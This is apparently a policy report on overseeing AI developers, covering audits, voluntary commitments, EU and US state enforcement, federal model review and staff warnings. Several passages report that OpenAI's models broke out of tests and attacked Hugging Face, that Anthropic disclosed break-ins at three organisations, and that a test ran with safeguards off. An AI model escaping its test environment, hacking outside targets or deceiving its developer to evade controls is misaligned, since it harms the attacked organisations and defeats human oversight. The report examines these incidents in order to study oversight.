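Inspections don't guarantee good work, but they reveal failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. In 46% of the audits that the accounting board examined in 2023, its staff found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

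The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may not explain the whole effect. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a developer's safeguards are. Still, the accord lets companies choose their own auditors, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

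### The 2023 White House commitments

There is some evidence on how well companies keep promises that nobody checks. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, 480 scores in all, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

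The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Of the other companies that later signed the 2026 accord, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. That figure is inflated because companies that don't make such content passed automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others scored above 66.7%. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

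A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the researchers counted only public evidence. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its work with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should state what evidence would show that they had been kept, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months.

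### Whether developers follow their own frameworks

There is less evidence on safety frameworks, and it consists mostly of disputes about individual releases. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety document, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Security researchers raised concerns. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's policy focuses on deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't cover. OpenAI could therefore skip the document without clearly breaking its policy, but it also decided what counted as plausible.

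In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. Outsiders could compare both readings with the published text, but they couldn't see which one OpenAI's staff had used before the release.

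Ambiguity is a weaker defence in Astra's case, because OpenAI restarted its largest training run before announcing that it had the safeguards its framework required. The company may have settled on those safeguards before the restart. An internal auditor could have checked the dates in meeting records and told the directors whether the company had followed its own rule.

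## Enforcement by public authorities

Directors may do nothing about a bad report from an internal auditor. A public authority can act against a company even if the directors disagree, provided the law gives it the power and it finds out about the problem in time.

### Five steps of enforcement

When a public authority detects a possible breach, it first demands information from the company. It can then order the company to make changes, fine it and, in the worst cases, take the product off the market. Most cases should end early because the company fixes the problem. The later steps still matter, since a company is likely to answer a demand for information more fully when the authority can fine it.

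| Step | European Commission | California, New York and Illinois | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Complaints, whistleblowers, incident reports and its own evaluations | Published documents, incident reports and tips | Tests that developers volunteer for |
| Demand information | Yes, including access to the model | Through the attorneys general's ordinary powers of investigation | Not under the June 2026 executive order |
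| Order a change | Yes | Not directly; an attorney general has to go to court | Not under the order |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation, through a court | Not under the order, though breaking export controls carries penalties |
| Withdraw from the market | Yes | No general power | In effect, through export controls |

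The Commission can take every enforcement step. The states rely mainly on the threat of a fine. The federal government has taken the last step without a published procedure for the earlier ones.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The rules had applied for a year before that, but the office could only ask companies to follow them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

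The office depends partly on others to detect problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool, a secure tool for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents.

If the office suspects a breach, it can demand documents. If those leave doubts, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows evaluators to request the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company may have to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. When the Commission judges an expert's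 independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, but a company that refuses the Commission's evaluators risks a fine.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request. Before making one, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules.

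The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the same maximum for giving misleading answers or refusing access, so a company can't lower the maximum fine by hiding evidence. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

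The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the break-ins at three organisations, which Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was already talking to both companies on July 31. Both handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

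Receiving a request isn't a sign that a provider broke the rules. The office sent its first requests to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, said in October that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

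On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, it had not announced an investigation of either company.

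Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers incidents in which two companies' models broke out during tests. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", but neither company intended to test its models on real targets.

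People who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission could instead argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That argument would probably be easier to make if the model involved, or a closely related one, was already on sale in the EU. If the lawyers are right, the authority with the strongest powers over AI developers can't use them at the stage when these break-ins happened.

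### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most powerful models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), their definitions of catastrophic risk are virtually identical. Each definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack carried out without human supervision.

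| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same developers, for models with a link to New York | Much the same developers |
| What they must publish | A safety framework and transparency reports on new models | The same | The same |
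| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Every year from 2028, for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
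| Who enforces it | Attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general; the state's emergency management agency administers it |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

New York first passed a stricter law, then amended it to match California's more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's shorter deadline for incident reports starts when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so the developer can't wait to finish its own investigation. California goes further in protecting whistleblowers. Its law forbids retaliation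 against staff who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous channel for them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York also makes large developers register. They must file a statement of their ownership and contact details before operating a frontier model in the state, and they pay fees that fund the programme. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* puts the penalty for failing to comply at up to $1,000 a day. That is at most $365,000 a year, a negligible sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. Registration is still useful because it gives the state a list of the companies it must oversee.

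Illinois has added the strongest check by requiring outside audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law as the first in the United States to do so. The audit tests whether a company followed its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

Even the highest state penalties are small by European standards. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, while the EU could fine the same developer 3%. The gap widens as companies grow, because the states' maximum per violation stays the same.

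The states' authority may also shrink. KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government could challenge or override some state AI laws, although it thinks similar state laws could together become a national standard in practice. Illinois has partly prepared for federal rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must list any federal requirements at least as strict as its own, and meeting those can then count as compliance.

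### What California cannot yet verify

SB 53 requires companies to keep the promises they make in their own frameworks, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify that they do. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. None of these would reliably reveal that a company had skipped a test it promised to run.

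Incident reports should help, but SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's Hugging Face attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his broader bill, considers the narrower coverage a mistake.

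Even when a developer reports an incident, the state may not be able to establish what happened. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A company could report on time and still lose the logs that would explain the incident. Outsiders can't easily investigate either, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), though the state may share them with legislators and the federal government.

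Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic to the law in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the risks are still uncertain, since acting too early could lock in bad rules and acting too late could expose people to serious harm. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and has public bodies check their claims.

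But Singer, Ziosi and colleagues find that California needs more capacity to do this checking. It must strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They say early decisions, such as how detailed a safety framework must be and which incident reports officials should examine first, will shape enforcement for years. If California accepts vague frameworks, its attorney general will have few clear promises to enforce.

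The contributors' varied experience with the subject is a strength of the report but also a reason for some caution. One has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which must file them.

California has started to build the missing capacity. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that creates state-approved auditors whom companies may choose to hire, and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and recommend, by November 16, whether to make independent verification mandatory. The agencies were also to make recommendations on auditors who work inside companies, emergency shutdowns and broader incident reporting.

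### The federal government's secret threshold

The federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to develop a framework for testing powerful models before release. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides which models count as "covered". The tests behind that decision may be classified.

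The White House presented the framework to leading AI companies in early August, and they agreed to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. It appears not to cover models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

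Unlike most rules, the framework may cover models that developers use only internally. During the review, developers would reportedly have to keep a model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and limit their own employees' use. But these requirements would start only when the developer submitted the model, which could be too late, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face well before release.

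Keeping a threshold secret prevents developers from training a model to score just below it. Publishing the tests could also reveal which attacks the government fears most. But secrecy means that developers can't predict whether the government will want to review their models, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies alike.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a compromise in which the government would keep its detailed tests secret but publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. Export rules have long worked this way. For example, they stated the encryption key length above which controls applied, while the government's own methods stayed classified. De Mooy also wants releases to go ahead when the 30 days run out unless the government can name a legal power to stop them.

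### How Anthropic had to withdraw two models

The government had already shown that it could stop a release without the framework. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Hospitals, banks and other customers that had built services on the models lost access without warning. The models returned on July 1.

Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a general rule, and the law exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review. These features make sense when a shipment of missile parts is about to leave port, but they give a software company little chance to argue its case before its customers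 lose access.

At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to selected organisations for two weeks before releasing it more widely. De Mooy notes that about 100 organisations had access to restricted models in August, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. An excluded company could fall behind a competitor with access and have no way to appeal.

### Is this a licensing system?

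*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute made a similar charge in August. Developers hand over their models before release, officials decide which ones need review, and Anthropic's case shows what can happen when the government objects. De Mooy thinks companies probably comply because resisting would hurt them more.

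The government disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" in the order itself. This is legally correct, because an executive order can't create a licensing system that Congress hasn't authorised, and a developer that releases a model without offering it for review breaks no rule in the order.

But the denial doesn't address the critics' main point, because the pressure comes from export controls rather than the order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer knows that the Commerce Department could withdraw its model afterwards. In some ways, its position is worse than that of a company that needs a licence, because a proper licensing system would have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information on its framework as of early November.

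Some members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a law. Nolan reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would give the work to a civilian-led federal system. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argues that people outside the national security agencies should be able to see and question the rules.

### What happened under New York City's hiring law

The new laws on powerful models are too recent to show whether they work. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, offers better evidence of how companies respond to a binding AI rule. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants, which employers may use only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software at least ten business days before using it.

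The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants, much as a job applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

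The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such software, and others may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a CV can therefore decide that it doesn't need an audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright, Muenster and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is exempt from one that is breaking the law.

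The law also gives employers a reason to stay silent. Rejected applicants could use a low published impact ratio as evidence in a lawsuit, and an employer that publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't use the software.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints and received only two during the audit period. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

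The city was always likely to receive few complaints, because applicants learn about a tool mainly from the notice, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't send one. The main weakness is detection rather than the fines, which run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year with one unaudited tool could cost about $546,500. That is a serious sum for many employers, but it deters few if the city almost never finds a violation.

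Local Law 144 let each employer decide privately whether the law applied to it. Laws on powerful models have mostly avoided this mistake by using computing power and, in the states, revenue to define who is covered. Outsiders can estimate both. The EU also requires developers to notify the Commission when a model reaches its computing threshold. But developers still make the first judgement about whether an event is serious enough to report, so incidents could go unreported, as hiring audits did.

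### Staff, access and speed

Supporters of binding rules can point to how companies behave without them. Companies scored an average of 53% on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and the September 2026 accord has no stated penalties. The EU's inquiries offer a more direct comparison between voluntary and binding rules. After the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents inadequate, it could demand better ones under threat of a fine.

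Opponents reply that regulators can't keep up with the companies. Staffing is the easiest part of that claim to check. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that the office had more than 140 staff in 2026, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Pour Demain, a research group cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office can also consult a panel of 60 outside experts, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents in October, according to the European Commission. But panel members have other jobs and can't replace full-time investigators.

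Access is less of a problem in the EU, where the law lets evaluators see nearly everything a company's staff can see, but the EU's AI Office may not have enough staff to use that access. American state authorities are in a weaker legal position because they depend largely on what companies choose to write in their frameworks and reports.

The opponents' best argument is that enforcement is slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. If it opened a case against OpenAI this month and moved at the same pace, a fine would come in December 2028, long after the models involved were out of date. Interim measures could work much faster, but the Commission would have to be confident enough to block a major product on initial evidence. The US government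 withdrew Anthropic's models quickly, in part because it did not have to follow a public procedure.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This makes sense for technical requirements. A law that named today's hacking tests would soon be useless, since Astra has already scored 100% on one of them. But duties to keep logs, report break-ins and give auditors access don't go out of date when a new model appears.

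A shortage of staff is a better argument for designing rules carefully than for having none. Illinois will make developers pay for their own annual audits, so the state won't have to send inspectors to every company, and New York's registration fees will help fund its new office. Neither arrangement guarantees good enforcement. An auditor the company chooses may be lenient, and the state will still need staff who can recognise a bad audit.

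## Buy-in and a culture of risk ownership

A regulator can demand every document a company holds, but not a warning that an engineer decided not to write, and the company's own governing body has the same problem. Project teams decide which systems and results the body sees, managers decide what happens after it rules, and the staff closest to a system are usually the first to know when something is wrong. When a software update made the fictional hospital group's sepsis tool ignore high temperatures after surgery, nurses on the surgical wards probably saw feverish patients without an alert weeks before the quality office counted the missed cases. Whether the nurses told anyone depended on how they expected their report to be handled.

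Buy-in is the willingness of managers and staff to follow an oversight body's decisions and bring problems to it. A charter can't create buy-in, and legal authority is a poor substitute for it, as OpenAI's nonprofit directors learned when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

### Executives, product teams and outsiders

Executives supply money, staff time and a willingness to lose revenue when the body says no. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said the chief executive oversaw AI governance, and 17% said the board of directors did. Organisations where the chief executive oversaw it tended to report larger profits from AI. That may persuade other executives to take an interest, but the survey didn't measure whether these organisations' AI was safer.

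A product team can defeat a governing body without disobeying it. It can submit a system the week before launch, when any change would be expensive, or answer only the questions on the form. An order from the chief executive won't prevent this, because the chief executive doesn't know what the team left out either.

Outsiders such as patients, customers and independent researchers also have information the body needs, and they will stop reporting problems if nobody responds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), which retells a New York Times investigation, describes two such reports to OpenAI. In July 2026, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, at first disparaged the researchers in a shared chat channel, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500.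 In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report sat in OpenAI's official programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who acted promptly. A researcher without friends there might have given up. OpenAI says it acts on such reports immediately.

### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

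For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them worked on the fairness or wider social effects of AI products, in jobs ranging from engineering to law, and 21 were in the United States. The researchers found some of them through other interviewees. They grouped the answers into practices that were common, emerging or hoped for.

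Fourteen of the 26 interviewees worked on these problems alone, and 11 did so outside their official jobs. Most described organisations that acted only under outside pressure. Some got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model it was about to use. One interviewee said that people tended to respond to a new concern by asking "Whose job is this?", which is to be expected when an organisation has no risk owners.

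Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed a company with these problems. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to investors, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. A company where any one of thousands of employees could permanently stop a product would probably release very little, though people who had spent years persuading colleagues would understandably want that power. A right to pause work until a governing body decides would keep much of the veto's benefit.

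Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at this persuasion in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks and other events in 2022. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

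Engineers and product managers were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but the ethics staff had little authority over them. Executives set launch dates, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when there was little time to change it. Ethics staff therefore relied on tact. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another worked out who had the most influence on each team before presenting any results. Frequent reorganisations made these relationships fragile, and an intern on one team had three bosses in three months.

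Success was also hard to measure. Engineers who received a tool for testing fairness asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. A governing body can remove this obstacle by setting a threshold. It can do less about the personal risk to employees. One interviewee left a company because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection.

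Academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of his company for racial bias in its algorithms. Yet the director, who did not work on ethics, said in an interview that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced.

Both studies are small, and people who agree to discuss their frustrations may be more frustrated than their colleagues. Both also describe a period before developers had safety frameworks or legal duties to follow them. But some of their findings have lasted. Most organisations still had no clearly designated roles for responsible AI in 2025, so staff probably still often ask whose job it is.

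At the largest developers, staff now object more openly and in greater numbers. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) relayed an Axios report that staff at both companies feared their new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused managers of putting the race with competitors first. Nobody has surveyed a representative sample of these companies' staff, so it is unclear how many agree.

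### Google's advisory council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. Its eight outside members were to advise the company on subjects such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. They would have met four times that year, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019).

The council never got that far. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher Google had named to it, withdrew within a week and said it wasn't the "right forum", Mobile World Live reported. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* explains that they objected to her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change.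 The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, also revived a dispute over military uses of Google's AI. Google closed the council on April 4. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, had announced it in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), which now says that the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

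The design was weak even without the protests. A council that meets four times a year and can only advise would struggle to examine a single product before launch. Google also seems to have chosen the members without finding out how its staff would react.

The cultural problem was a lack of trust. In 2018, employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and a year later many were unwilling to accept the company's choice of ethical advisers. A governing body should want staff who are willing to object, but these employees couldn't do so until the members' names were public. Google could have asked them for nominations, though it would still have needed to appoint some people they disliked, because a council that shares the staff's opinions can't tell executives much that they haven't already heard from staff.

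### Axon's drones

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a better record. In 2019, the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In May 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers.

On May 24, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Within days, nine of the 12 resigned and Axon paused the project. Rick Smith, the chief executive, said he had meant to start a discussion. He called it unfortunate that some members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

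The design was flawed because it let Axon announce a product its board hadn't reviewed. Even a required two-week wait would have given the members time to respond to the school plan, which went well beyond the police trial they had voted on. The chief executive was responsible for the cultural failure, because he treated an emergency as a reason to go around his advisers. Four members had supported the police trial, so an armed drone was open to debate. Axon had followed the board's advice in 2019, but it was evidently unwilling to do so on a plan its chief executive felt strongly about.

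The resignations probably helped to stop the project. They also left Axon without most of the people who knew enough about its products to criticise them, so a board can use resignation in this way only once.

### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI took no extra security measures in response.

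Other staff had complained about security for years. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter, says these staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board of directors. One concern was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

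OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokespeople told reporters that it takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and invests heavily in security. They also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly restricted places. But one spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety practices faster. In its own report on the attack, the company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

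Hindsight makes a correct warning look more obvious than it was. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and most aren't followed by a disaster. Still, the two employees had identified a real weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test with some safeguards switched off, and the guardrails it uses in its products would have classified the attack as unsafe.

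The procedure was flawed because their warning went to executives trying to meet a release date. Staff told The New York Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions. A better procedure would have sent a copy of the warning to the Safety and Security Committee and required a written answer by a set date. The culture was also at fault, because the executives answered a safety question by talking about the schedule, and an employee who gets that answer twice may stop asking.

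OpenAI's behaviour after the attack gives reasons for both hope and doubt. In August, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. Years of internal complaints seem to have achieved much less, which fits the pattern Rakova and colleagues found of organisations acting under outside pressure. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). 凤凰网 adds that researchers had raised concerns about the model, so this time the company acted on a warning.

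Within days, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said the company objected to how they communicated with outside safety groups. The third, Jasmine Wang, said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, to which she had once had legitimate access. All three called the reasons pretexts. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and the company told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once.

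Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of OpenAI's employees probably can't either. This uncertainty is harmful whoever is right, because a safety researcher who doesn't know why three colleagues lost their jobs may keep quiet. OpenAI can't publish everything in a personnel file, but it could let the chair of the Safety and Security Committee review any dismissal of safety staff and tell employees whether the evidence supported it.

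### Peer review in the nuclear industry

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators had to build a habit of admitting problems. By the end of that year, they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work and compare what they do with the industry's best practice.

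The political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO got executives to care about the results. It rated each plant and disclosed the ratings at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among peers who knew its rating. The ratings also affected each plant's insurance premiums. Executives accepted this because another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

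Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO deserves only part of the credit, since the federal regulator also tightened its rules and each shutdown cost the operator money. Peer review has had clear failures too. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The company replaced its top managers only after the regulator closed the plant in 1987 because control-room operators were sleeping on duty. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

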